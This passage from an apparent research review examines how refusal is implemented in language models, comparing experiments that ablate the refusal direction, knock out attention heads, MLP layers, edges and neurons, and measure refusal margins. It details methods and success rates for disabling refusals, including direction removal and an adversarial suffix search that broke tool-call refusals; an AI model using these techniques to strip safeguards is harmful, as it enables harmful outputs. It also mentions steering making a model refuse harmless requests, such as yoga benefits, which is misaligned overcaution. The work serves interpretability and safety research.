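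Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy, but it differs from the redundancy that GPT-2's backups provide. For the eleven name-mover and backup heads, the same ratio is 1.9, because the backups hide the damage until they are removed too. A ratio below 1 means that the single removals already do overlapping damage. A chain of features, each depending on the one before it, would produce this pattern. The features could plausibly form such a chain, since each group contained features from three successive depths.

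The ratio can also fall below 1 without any interaction, because it is calculated from the sizes of the effects without their signs. If removing A raises a later feature by 1.0 and removing B lowers it by 0.5, and the effects add, removing both raises it by 0.5 and the ratio is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. The one group that combined different pathways had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the same-pathway average, so the pattern does not seem to depend on the features having related functions. Only a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects points to a backup, and none of the eight groups had such an effect overall.

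## Removing the refusal direction from every layer

The GPT-2 experiments removed particular heads, while the best-known experiment on refusal, by Arditi and colleagues, removed a direction in the residual stream that any head or MLP layer can write to. The common claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from this experiment. The experiment is strong evidence that refusal depends on a shared signal, but it reveals much less about the components that produce the signal.

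### One direction in 13 models

Let r be a vector of length 1 that points along the refusal direction, from harmless requests towards harmful ones. The amount of an activation x that lies along r is the dot product x · r, and removing it gives

x′ = x − (x · r) r

Geometrically, this operation projects x onto the plane at right angles to r and changes nothing else. In two dimensions, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (7, 6), the dot product is 4.2 + 4.8 = 9, so the operation subtracts 9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.4, 7.2) and leaves (1.6, −1.2), which has a dot product of zero with r. A model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and the projection removes one of them.

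Arditi and colleagues applied the projection at every token position and after every attention and MLP step, so no layer could use the direction. Before the removal, the 13 models, from five families, refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Afterward, most of these refusals disappeared. The researchers also added the harmful-minus-harmless difference to the activations at a single layer while the models read 100 harmless requests, and the models refused these too. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

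Removing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. A general breakdown of the models therefore does not explain the loss of refusal here, although it does explain the loss when Kwon zeroed the first attention layer.

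### A shared signal and its writers

Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the signal along r is also a sum. If o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs written so far, including the initial token vector, then

x · r = o₁ · r + o₂ · r + …

Projecting out the refusal direction at every layer sets the total refusal signal to zero, however many components contribute to it. For example, the signal might normally have a strength of 10 in each of three models.

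| Who writes the signal | Intact | Without the main writer | Without the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head writes 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten heads write 1 each | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| One head writes 10, and a second writes 10 if the first is missing | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last column is the same in every row. In the third model, the backup may well respond to the loss, but the projection erases what it writes. Removing the direction from every layer therefore cannot show whether the components that write to it back each other up.

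Removing the refusal direction from every layer is more like removing a signalling molecule from an animal than knocking out one of its genes. Neutralizing all the thyroid hormone in an animal's blood would slow its metabolism. This would show that metabolism depends on the hormone, but not whether one gland or several make it, or whether one gland could make up for the loss of another.

Removing r rules out one kind of redundancy. If the models had a second signal that could trigger refusal equally well without r, most refusals would have survived. So for these requests, the signal has no adequate backup. The components that write the signal, including several attention heads that Arditi and colleagues identified, may still have backups, as may the components that read it.

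Arditi and colleagues point out that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. If a model first detects harm and then decides to refuse, blocking either step would end refusal.

### Removing the direction at one layer

Removing the direction at a single layer differs from removing it at every layer because later components can write the signal again. Foo and Lee (2026) tested single-layer removal in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, using five models that attach a speech front end to a text model. For each layer they tested, they computed that layer's refusal direction, removed it there and measured the refusal margin on spoken requests.

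In Qwen2.5-Omni, the main model tested, the average margin on harmful requests was 6.85. Removing the direction at a layer a little past the middle of the text model lowered the margin by 7.10, to −0.25. Removing it at a much earlier layer lowered the margin by only 0.10, although the direction there already separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. The margin therefore barely depended on the early layer's copy of this information. Later components may read the information from somewhere else, or they may restore the signal after it has been erased.

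To test for such repair, Foo and Lee removed the directions from eight consecutive layers at once, starting with the early one. The margin fell by 6.01. This is consistent with the layers compensating for one another but does not establish it, because removing the direction from the last of the eight layers has a large effect on its own.

Another test supports a shared signal. After removing the direction at the middle layer, Foo and Lee restored the signal's original strength at the last position of the prompt, which is one number per request. This recovered 95% of the lost margin, while doing the same with a random direction recovered none. However, part of the signal reflects phrasing, because the harmful requests were ordinary commands and the harmless ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally phrased harmless requests, removing it lowered the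 margin by only 1.79.

Similar changes in the margin also had very different effects on what the models wrote.

| Model | Margin before removal | Change in margin | Sum | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49% |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10% |

The two models whose margins would stay above zero kept nearly all their refusals. A threshold would explain this without any backup, since these models had more margin to lose. The match is rough, because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs and the margin covers only the first token of the answer. But someone who counted only refusals might conclude that DeSTA has a backup for the direction and Qwen does not.

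### What counts as zero

The projection sets the signal to zero, but zero need not mean that the signal is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that activations have to be measured from a reference point. A linear function of x has no constant term, so it is zero when x is zero. An affine function adds a constant, so the point that corresponds to "no refusal" can lie anywhere. Marshall and colleagues use the average activation on harmless requests, n, as the reference point. Their version of the removal is

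x′ = x − (x · r) r + (n · r) r

The last term puts back the amount of signal that a harmless request typically has.

Removing the refusal direction sets the signal along it to zero, and the effect depends on where zero lies relative to the signal's averages on harmful and harmless requests. Suppose those averages are 8 and 3. Moving the signal from 8 to 3 would make a harmful request look harmless, but moving it to 0 overshoots, changing it by 8 instead of 5, or 1.6 times as much as intended. If the averages are 3 and −5 instead, moving the signal to 0 covers only 3 of the 8 units between them, so the removal is only partial. Setting a neuron's activation to zero causes the same problem on the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues.

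Marshall and colleagues tested Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary instead of looking back with attention heads. When they set its refusal signal to zero, the model produced strings of numbers and word fragments. When they set the signal to the harmless average, it wrote coherent text and no longer refused. The first test alone could not have shown whether the direction was specific to refusal or whether the model needed it to write at all.

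Two ways of controlling the refusal signal gave different results in Llama 3 8B. Adding a fixed amount left the result dependent on how strong the signal already was, so the model could refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one at the same setting. Fixing the signal at a chosen level made the model treat both kinds of request much more alike. Some difference remained, and the best results came from levels slightly beyond the averages for harmful and harmless requests. This could mean that the estimated direction is a little off, or that the model also carries information about refusal elsewhere.

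### Llama 2 with and without its system prompt

A system prompt is the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from six models, then gave them 159 harmful requests with and without each model's default system prompt. The table shows the share of responses that a classifier judged harmful.

| Model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
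|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

In the Llama 2 models, the system prompt prevented most of the harmful responses that removing the refusal direction would otherwise have allowed. In the Qwen models, it made little difference or slightly increased harmful responses. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that this difference alone does not explain the gap and that the two families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

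These figures do not count refusals directly, and a response can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when Arditi and colleagues asked one altered Llama 3 model for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that no such proof exists. Even so, a rate of 4.4% means that removing the direction largely failed to make Llama-2 70B produce harmful answers.

One possible reason is masking, where a second route to refusal goes unnoticed until someone removes the first. Suppose the margin is −4 without the signal, and the signal adds 10. Removing the signal then ends refusal. If the system prompt raises the starting point from −4 to +2 by some other route, the model refuses even without the signal. With the signal intact, the model refuses whether or not the system prompt has this effect.

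Alternatively, the removal may have been incomplete. Arditi and colleagues computed the direction from requests without a system prompt. If Llama 2 represents the refusal signal along a somewhat different direction when the prompt is present, the projection would miss part of it. Recomputing the direction with the system prompt in place would help separate the two explanations. If the model still refused most requests after the new direction was removed, a second route to refusal would be more likely.

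The importance of the refusal direction may depend on conditions, as it does for many yeast genes. A yeast strain with a broken gene for making the amino acid histidine dies on a medium that lacks histidine but grows well on one that supplies it, where the gene seems unnecessary. Llama 2's system prompt may similarly supply something the model otherwise gets from the refusal direction.

### Refusing in conversation and in tool calls

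Refusal also depends on whether a model can call tools, which are programs that, for instance, send an email or query a database. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in two forms, one asking for a prose answer and the other for tool calls. All eight refused less often when asked for tool calls. The refusal rate fell from 94% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 94% to 78% in Gemma-4-12B. Making the tools visible while still asking for prose accounted for a substantial part of the drop.

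Rodríguez and colleagues then weakened the refusal direction in steps, using only requests that a model had refused both in conversation and as tool calls. In every model where both kinds of refusal eventually broke down, refusal of tool calls broke down with less weakening. Refusal in conversation often persisted at every level of weakening that left the model able to carry out harmless tasks. An experimenter who tested only a level that broke down refusal of tool calls but not refusal in conversation would conclude that the model needs the direction only for refusing tool calls.

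The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because a direction may fit one form of request better than the other. For most of the models, they could not compute a separate direction for conversation because the models complied too rarely to provide a comparison. They found the same order with an attack that does not use the direction, an automated search for added text that makes the model comply. Within the same search budget, this attack broke all the tested tool-call refusals in Llama-3.1-70B and none of the conversational ones, although they tested each model on only 8 to 12 requests.

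Different thresholds could produce this pattern even if both kinds of refusal used the same signal. Suppose a harmful request produces a signal of 8, and the model refuses in conversation when the signal exceeds 2 but refuses a tool call only when it exceeds 6. The model initially refuses in both cases, but halving the signal to 4 ends only the tool-call refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues found evidence of such a difference. Among requests rated equally harmful based on the model's activations, the model refused more often in conversation, and the gap was widest for those rated least harmful.

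But the threshold is probably not the only difference. The directions that separated harmful from harmless requests in the two forms had cosines of 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Repeated estimates within one form had cosines of at least 0.94. In seven of the eight models, the researchers also selected the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in one form relative to the other. Replacing these neurons with their average values weakened that form's harm signal more than replacing the other form's neurons did, so the two forms rely on partly different neurons. This experiment measured the harm signal, not refusal itself, and a similar test on attention heads gave no consistent result.

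Some yeast mutants fail in heat because their weakened protein no longer works well enough, and the tool-call condition is similar. In both cases, the function may have less margin before it fails. Neither case requires a backup that exists in one environment and is missing in the other.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues computed their direction from harmful requests, but models decline other requests too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of request that models decline, computing a separate direction for each kind in a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others were incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treated the model as a person, such as "Why did you hit me?"

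In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and crime, and −0.06, almost a right angle, between those for incomplete questions and for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Chance does not explain these differences, because repeated estimates for the same kind of refusal had average cosines of at least 0.95.

Joad and colleagues then removed a direction based on safety requests and counted the refusals that remained.

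| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Has no definite answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |

With the safety direction removed, most of the refusal rates on non-safety requests are between 0.3 and 0.5, and Joad and colleagues conclude that these refusals involve additional directions. But Gemma had refused every request in this test, so removing the safety direction also ended 55% to 66% of its non-safety refusals. The researchers chose requests that Gemma refused, so the starting rates for Llama and Qwen are unknown.

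They also tried the opposite intervention, pushing the models along each direction. At high strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. At a lower strength, the share of harmless requests it refused ranged from 47% for the incomplete-question direction to 100% for several of the safety directions. The directions look interchangeable mainly when refusal is close to its maximum.

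The refusals were still worded differently. Pushing Gemma along the direction for questions that treat it as a person produced refusals that all cited its own limitations, even when the request was harmful. Pushing it along the direction for incomplete questions usually produced a statement that it did not understand. Joad and colleagues tested whether the difference came from the type of refusal rather than the topic by rewriting safety requests to keep their subject but ask for something the model cannot do. A direction computed from the rewritten requests raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings had no such effect.

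### Several backups or several descriptions of one signal?

If each kind of refusal has its own direction, the directions might be backups, so that the model still refuses when one is removed. They might also be imperfect descriptions of a single signal, which can look as if it had backups because of geometry alone. Suppose refusal depends on a signal along r, and a researcher removes a nearby direction, a, whose cosine with r is k. Projecting out a removes a fraction k² of the signal and leaves 1 − k². With a cosine of 0.5, 75% of the signal is left, which may be enough for the model to refuse without anything compensating for the loss.

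The results for Gemma suggest that this kind of failure is common. On a mixed set of requests that Gemma had refused, removing each of the 11 directions in turn ended between 0% and 14% of the refusals. Removing the direction for hate speech ended fewer than 1% of the safety refusals, which include refusals of hate speech. But removing a direction computed from a different selection of safety requests ended 96% of the safety refusals. If the refusals had 11 backups, removing this one direction should not have ended so many of them. More likely, the first 11 estimates largely missed the signal that later components use.

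Joad and colleagues also computed pooled directions from requests of all 11 kinds. They report that removing such a direction suppressed refusal broadly, by 70% to 87% depending on the model, but their detailed results list those figures under directions built from other selections of requests. Removing the pooled directions ended 27% to 46% of refusals on average, and the results varied widely with the requests used to compute them. This was still more than most of the single-category directions achieved, as one would expect if averaging brings the estimate closer to a shared signal.

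Different kinds of refusal also share internal features. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features. For each kind of refusal in Gemma, they listed the 1,000 features most specific to refused requests. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. The researchers interpret these as a shared core, with other features shaping the style of the refusal. These counts may overstate how much the kinds of refusal share, because the researchers compared ten of the 11 kinds with the same pool of harmless requests, and such long lists may include many features that hardly distinguish refusal from compliance.

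Joad and colleagues summarize Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) as finding that several independent directions, rather than a single shared signal, can mediate refusal, and that these directions form "concept cones". A cone of this kind contains every vector made by adding a few basic directions in positive amounts. With two basic directions, the cone is a wedge containing infinitely many directions.

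Even a cone of refusal directions does not imply that the directions back each other up. Arditi and colleagues say that a direction mediates refusal when adding it causes refusal and removing it ends refusal. If removing any one of several directions ends refusal, the others cannot replace it. The directions might be successive steps in a chain that runs from detecting harm to declining the request. That would fit work by Zhao and colleagues, cited by Rodríguez and colleagues, in which harmfulness and refusal had separate representations. Or the directions might each contribute to a margin that is too small to survive the loss of any one of them. If two directions were true backups, adding either would cause refusal, but removing only one would leave refusal intact.

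A double knockout of directions could distinguish backups from overlapping descriptions. Suppose directions a and b each have a cosine of k with the true signal and a cosine of c with each other. Removing either one takes away k² of the signal, and removing both takes away

2k² / (1 + c)

If c is positive, as it is for nearly all the pairs that Joad and colleagues measured, the combined loss is less than the sum of the two single losses. For example, with k = 0.7 and c = 0.5, each removal alone takes away 49%, and the two together take away 65%. With backups, each removal alone would cause a small loss, and the two together would cause a much larger one. This comparison again requires measuring the refusal margin rather than counting refusals.

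Joad and colleagues removed only one direction at a time, so their data cannot settle the question. In Gemma, removing a single well-chosen direction worked for safety refusals, which suggests that they share one signal. Removing the same direction ended only 25% of the other kinds of refusal, so those must depend partly on something else. This looks more like a division of labour between signals than like backup.

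## Removing the attention heads and layers that produce refusal

Erasing the refusal direction stops the signal no matter which components write it. Researchers have to interfere with the components themselves to find out how many contribute and whether they can replace one another. Two experiments that did this one attention head at a time gave opposite results.

### One head in Llama 2, 336 heads in Qwen

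In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) altered a single attention head in each of two chat models. This raised the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7b-v1.5. The requests came from three public collections, and a classifier judged answers of 128 tokens.

The head varied because Zhou and colleagues chose, for each request, the one whose alteration most changed the model's output probabilities. They also report a rate of 72% when they chose one head for a whole set of requests, so the effect does not depend on choosing a separate head for each request.

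None of Kwon's 336 single-head removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B lowered the refusal rate. Removing a whole attention layer from the middle of the model also left the rate at 100%. Removing more than that ended refusal only by making the output incoherent. With all attention removed, the model produced the same string of gibberish for every prompt, harmful or harmless.

Kwon also removed the attention layers of Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, one at a time. On 16 requests that the model normally refuses, only removing the first layer had a clear effect. Refusal fell to 69%, and the text became less coherent.

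### What could explain the difference

The requests probably do not explain the difference, because both experiments drew on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Choosing a head for each request does not explain it either. This method can find effects that an average hides. If 50 heads each controlled refusal on a different 2 requests out of 100, removing any one head would lower the refusal rate by only 2 points. But Kwon saw no fall for any head, so no removal worked on even one request.

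The scoring also differed, but that difference should have favoured the opposite result. Kwon counted stock refusal phrases, so any answer without one, even nonsense, would have lowered the measured refusal rate. Zhou and colleagues counted only answers in which a classifier found harmful content.

A more likely explanation is that the two experiments changed the heads in different ways. Zhou and colleagues made a head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so it still wrote to the residual stream, but its output was an average over all the preceding text. They also tried shrinking a head's output almost to nothing, which is close to what Kwon did, and this consistently raised the rate of harmful answers less than equal attention did.

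If a head's output is close to zero, it hardly matters where the head attends. Any additional effect of flattening over shrinking must therefore come from what the flattened head still outputs. Like the altered TSO1 protein in *Arabidopsis*, a flattened head may do more harm than a missing one. The comparison is not exact because the two methods may have selected different heads, but the rise to 64% probably overstates the effect of removing the head from Llama 2.

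A yes-or-no count of refusals may also miss contributions to refusal in Qwen. Kwon did not report the refusal margin. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) measured it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, and found an average of 4.9 on harmful requests. Removing random sets of connections between components lowered the margin by 0.2 to 0.4, which would hardly change a count of refusals. If the smaller model has a similar margin, a head could contribute two or three units of it without its removal changing the count.

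The change in the logits that Kwon used to confirm the removals proves that the head was gone, but it does not show whether the refusal tokens' logits fell relative to the others. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so moving every logit by 0.06 would produce the distance of 23 that Kwon measured.

### Which components write the signal

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much components contribute to the refusal signal without removing any of them. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, MLP layers supplied 38% of the signal just before the model's answer begins. The largest contributor among the attention heads accounted for 11.7% of the heads' combined score, the top ten accounted for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Contributions were similarly spread out in Llama-3.1-8B, where MLP layers supplied 30% of the signal.

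The percentages for heads leave out the MLP layers. As a rough estimate, the top ten heads supply 45% of the remaining 62% of the signal, or about 28% of the whole, and the largest head supplies about 7%. One of the ten writes against refusal, but the ten scores add up to 45% only if its score is counted as positive. The percentages therefore measure how strongly the heads write along the refusal direction, regardless of whether they promote or oppose refusal.

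None of the ten heads looks like a dedicated harm detector, because what they read from the residual stream matched the model's harm direction only weakly. Their contributions are so small that knocking out any one head in OLMo would probably leave most refusals intact, even if no head had a backup.

Measurements on an intact model cannot predict the result of a removal. For example, removing GPT-2's name mover heads did far less damage than their direct contribution suggested. A head can also matter more than its direct contribution suggests if later components depend on its output.

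The result of a removal in OLMo can depend heavily on the method. Reblitz-Richardson edited the model's weights so that selected components could no longer write along the refusal direction, and refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero. But projecting the direction out of one layer's output raised refusal from 62% to 78%. The model refused 33 requests it had answered before and answered 17 it had refused. Projecting out five random directions changed none of its decisions.

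A projection sets the signal to zero on every request, so it lowers a positive signal and raises a negative one. This could explain why decisions changed in both directions, although the two tests also used different layers.

### Silencing many components at once

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, intervened on whole attention layers and MLP layers in four models. They removed a component's contribution to the refusal signal by deleting only the part of its output that lies along the refusal direction.

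For each model, Siu and colleagues first found the layer at which removing the refusal direction produced the most harmful answers. They then looked for a small set of earlier components that would have nearly the same effect when silenced. Even the smallest model has 27 candidates, counting the initial token vectors, so there are more than 130 million possible sets. They therefore started with all the candidates silenced and restored them one by one, as long as the effect held. This took between 354 and 446 tests per model.

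They decided against building the set by adding one component at a time, because they would have to choose the first components while the model was still refusing. At that stage, a component that matters only in combination with others looks useless. Screening components with single knockouts has the same weakness.

In the table, 100% is the rate of harmful answers after removing the direction from the residual stream at the chosen layer. "The rest" means all the earlier components outside the set.

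| Model | Components in the set | Set silenced | Rest silenced | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 13 of 27 | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Phi4-Mini | 11 of 29 | 96.5% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-3.2-Small | 10 of 35 | 100.5% | 17.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 90.9% | 34.6% | 10.8% |

The sets make up 28% to 48% of the earlier components. Silencing all 35 of Mistral's earlier components produced harmful answers to 93.6% of the requests, compared with 85.9% for its set of ten, so Mistral's figure of 100.5% does not mean that the components outside the set contribute nothing.

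The four sets contain 32 MLP layers and 13 attention layers, although attention layers make the largest individual contributions. Removing only attention heads therefore leaves many contributors to the signal in place. This makes it more plausible that MLP layers helped sustain refusal in the model Kwon tested, though nobody has measured their contribution there.

Silencing everything can also damage abilities unrelated to refusal. In Phi4-Mini, it lowered scores by 22 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and 28 on school mathematics, while silencing the set lowered them by about 2 and 1. Some of this gap may arise because Siu and colleagues also left nearly half of the residual stream's dimensions unchanged when they tested the set. Even so, components outside the set may use the refusal direction for purposes other than refusal.

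### Are the other components a backup?

Siu and colleagues suggest that Mistral and Qwen3-4B encode refusal more redundantly than the other two models, because silencing the rest had some effect in those two. But most of the effect in Mistral may not come from silencing the rest. Removing a random direction gave 11.2% in Mistral and 10.8% in Qwen3-4B, probably because both models answer some harmful requests anyway. Subtracting these figures leaves an effect of about 7 points in Mistral and 24 in Qwen3-4B.

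Even the 24 points do not seem to come from a backup. Silencing only the set ended most refusals in all four models, although the other components could still write along the refusal direction and respond to the loss. If those components could replace the set, the models would have kept refusing. In Qwen3-4B, silencing either group ended some refusals, which suggests that refusing some requests requires both groups.

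In Gemma2-2B and Phi4-Mini, refusal appears to be localized, at least to a set of components. The models stop refusing when that set is removed and still refuse when the other components are removed. However, the sets in the four models supply only 50% to 63% of the difference in signal between harmful and harmless requests. If a model refuses only when the signal passes a threshold, a set that supplies a modest majority of the difference can look like the only source of refusal.

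These shares are also incomplete because they count only the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Siu and colleagues found that MLP layers tend to write along the refusal direction on both. In Qwen3-4B, two MLP layers appear to reduce refusal, but leaving either one active while silencing the rest of the set lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 10 percentage points.

For example, a layer that writes 5 on a harmless request and 4 on a harmful one contributes −1 to the difference, but silencing it still removes 4 from the signal on the harmful request. The set's share of the total signal may therefore be larger than its share of the difference.

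### Restoring one component at a time

Siu and colleagues also ran what they call leave-one-out tests. They began with a large group of silenced components and let one of them write normally again. Despite the name, this is the reverse of a single knockout. Geneticists would call it a rescue test, like returning one working gene to an animal that lacks several.

With all the components from the first stage of the search silenced, restoring any one of them made almost no difference. This fits a refusal signal that many components build up together. Siu and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the components are highly redundant. Ending refusal doesn't require silencing all of them, but if they could replace one another in producing refusal, restoring one should have been enough to bring it back.

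After the search reduced the group to its final size, restoring a single component brought back some refusals. By then, many more components were writing normally, so one more contribution could lift the signal over the threshold. This can happen even if the component is not a bottleneck in the intact model.

Other final sets also work. On more than half of the steps, at least two components were nearly tied as the next to drop. When Siu and colleagues broke these ties at random and compared four runs per model, 8 to 12 components appeared in every run and another 3 to 9 in only some. The rate of harmful answers varied by at most 2.8 percentage points. Knocking out one smaller contributor instead of another hardly matters, as one would expect if their contributions simply add up.

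None of these experiments removed a component completely. Suppose an early layer detects harm and records it along a different direction, which a later layer reads before writing the refusal signal. Silencing the early layer along the refusal direction would change nothing, because the layer writes nothing along that direction, but a full knockout would remove the record that the later layer needs. The sets therefore identify where the signal enters the residual stream, but may omit components that the writers depend on.

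### Two subgraphs in Qwen2.5-7B

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied edges, the connections through which one component's output enters another's input. They searched Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways for a subgraph, a limited set of edges, that carries refusal. One search ran directly from the input to the output. In the other, they first looked for edges that build up the refusal signal by a middle layer, then for edges that carry its effect from there to the output.

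Both subgraphs in the comparison had 10,699 edges. The researchers removed an edge by giving it the value it has in a run without the refusal direction. The table shows how many of 64 harmful requests the model refused.

| Subgraph | Only the subgraph intact | Only the subgraph removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search | 90.63% | 3.13% |
| Direct search | 51.56% | 6.25% |

The intact model refused 98.44%. Removing either subgraph nearly abolished refusal, so neither is a backup for the other.

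The two subgraphs also probably share many important edges. When only the two-stage subgraph was intact, every edge outside it was missing, including any that belonged only to the direct subgraph, yet the model still refused 91% of the requests. If the direct subgraph consisted mainly of different edges, refusal should have collapsed, as it did when the researchers removed that subgraph.

Some of the drop in refusals may come from the method. Projecting the refusal direction out everywhere, which affects every edge, left 31% of refusals intact, while altering only the edges of one subgraph left 3% or 6%. A partial intervention should not remove more refusals than the full one. Mixing normal and altered values may put the model in a state that neither a normal run nor a fully altered run produces.

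In another experiment, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu removed the 3,000 edges that scored highest for building the shared signal, and the refusal margin fell from 4.9 to −9.7. They then restored the signal's normal strength at the middle layer, which is one number per prompt token, and the margin rose to 4.1, reversing 94% of the drop. These edges therefore support refusal almost entirely by building the signal. When the model generated free text without them, it still refused 20.3% of the time, down from 93.8%.

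### The missing double knockouts

None of the experiments compares the separate and joint removal of two components on the refusal margin. The most plausible readings are therefore provisional.

| Model | Most plausible reading | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Undecided, because flattening a head may itself cause harm | The most influential head and the next one, each set to a neutral value, alone and together |
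| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Masking, by other heads or by MLP layers | An attention layer and an MLP layer, alone and together |
| OLMo-3-7B | Masking, judging by contributions alone | The ten largest heads, one at a time and together |
| Gemma2-2B and Phi4-Mini | Localization to a set of components, or masking of the rest by a threshold | Two halves of the set, alone and together |
| Mistral-3.2-Small and Qwen3-4B | Masking, with contributions spread more widely in Qwen3-4B | Two halves of the set, with and without the rest |
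| Qwen2.5-7B | Missing backup for the subgraph as a whole | The edges found by only one search, for each search and for both |

In Qwen2.5-7B, this interpretation applies only to the subgraph as a whole. Many of its ten thousand edges could be interchangeable, but removing them all together would not reveal this, just as removing an entire gene family would not reveal whether its members can replace one another.

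OLMo would be a good place to start, because Reblitz-Richardson has already ranked its heads. The model also refuses only about 60% of harmful requests, so many of its decisions may lie close to the threshold, where small changes are easier to see. If removing ten heads together lowers the margin by more than the sum of the drops from removing each one separately, some of the heads probably compensate for others, whereas if the two figures match, their effects are additive.

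Kevin Wang and colleagues found GPT-2's backup heads by removing the name movers. A similar approach in Qwen2.5-1.5B would avoid testing all 56,280 pairs of its 336 heads. A researcher could measure which heads write most of the signal, remove them, and then repeat the screen on the rest to look for heads that now matter more. The second screen would have to include the MLP layers, and both screens would have to record the margin.

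## Small sets of neurons that control refusal

Most of the components that Siu and colleagues silenced were MLP layers. Each of these layers has thousands of neurons, and perhaps only a few of them matter for refusal. Several research groups have found small sets of neurons that strongly affect refusal, but they intervened in different ways. Some copied values from another model, some deleted neurons that favour complying, and some deleted neurons that support refusal. Only the last kind of intervention directly tests whether refusal has a backup.

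### Copying neurons from a safer model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained three base models to follow instructions, then trained them further to avoid harmful answers. They selected the 20,000 neurons whose activations changed most in the second stage (3% to 6% of all neurons, depending on the model). As the less safe version wrote an answer, they replaced these neurons' activations at each token with the safer version's.

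They report that this restored over 90% of the safer version's performance. A second model scored how harmful the answers were. On one test set, copying the neurons closed 102% of the gap between the two versions for Llama 2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. On another, HarmBench, it closed 71% to 82%. Copying the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

The chosen neurons are therefore sufficient to make a less safe model much safer. The experiment doesn't show that they are necessary, because Chen and colleagues deleted nothing from the safer version. A different set might also have worked. The copied activations also reflect earlier neurons' computations, including those of neurons outside the set.

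In the nearest thing to a reverse test, Chen and colleagues took about 15,000 neurons that mattered for both helpfulness and safety, and copied their activations from models trained to be helpful into the safety-trained models. The answers became more harmful. But this replaced the original activations rather than removing them, and the new values may have actively pushed the models towards complying.

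### Testing the methods that select neurons

A set of neurons is only as informative as the method that selected it. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested seven selection methods. Their unit was a row of a weight matrix, which computes one number in a layer's output. Each method ranked all the rows by importance. The researchers then set either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked rows to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. They scored each method by

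gap = perplexity without the highest-ranked rows − perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows

A good method has a large gap because it ranks indispensable rows highest and dispensable rows lowest. The table shows four methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with 30% of the rows deleted. The second column is the correlation between each method's rankings from 8 texts and from 128 texts.

| Method | Stability of the ranking | Perplexity without lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without highest-ranked rows |
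|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Weights and input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |

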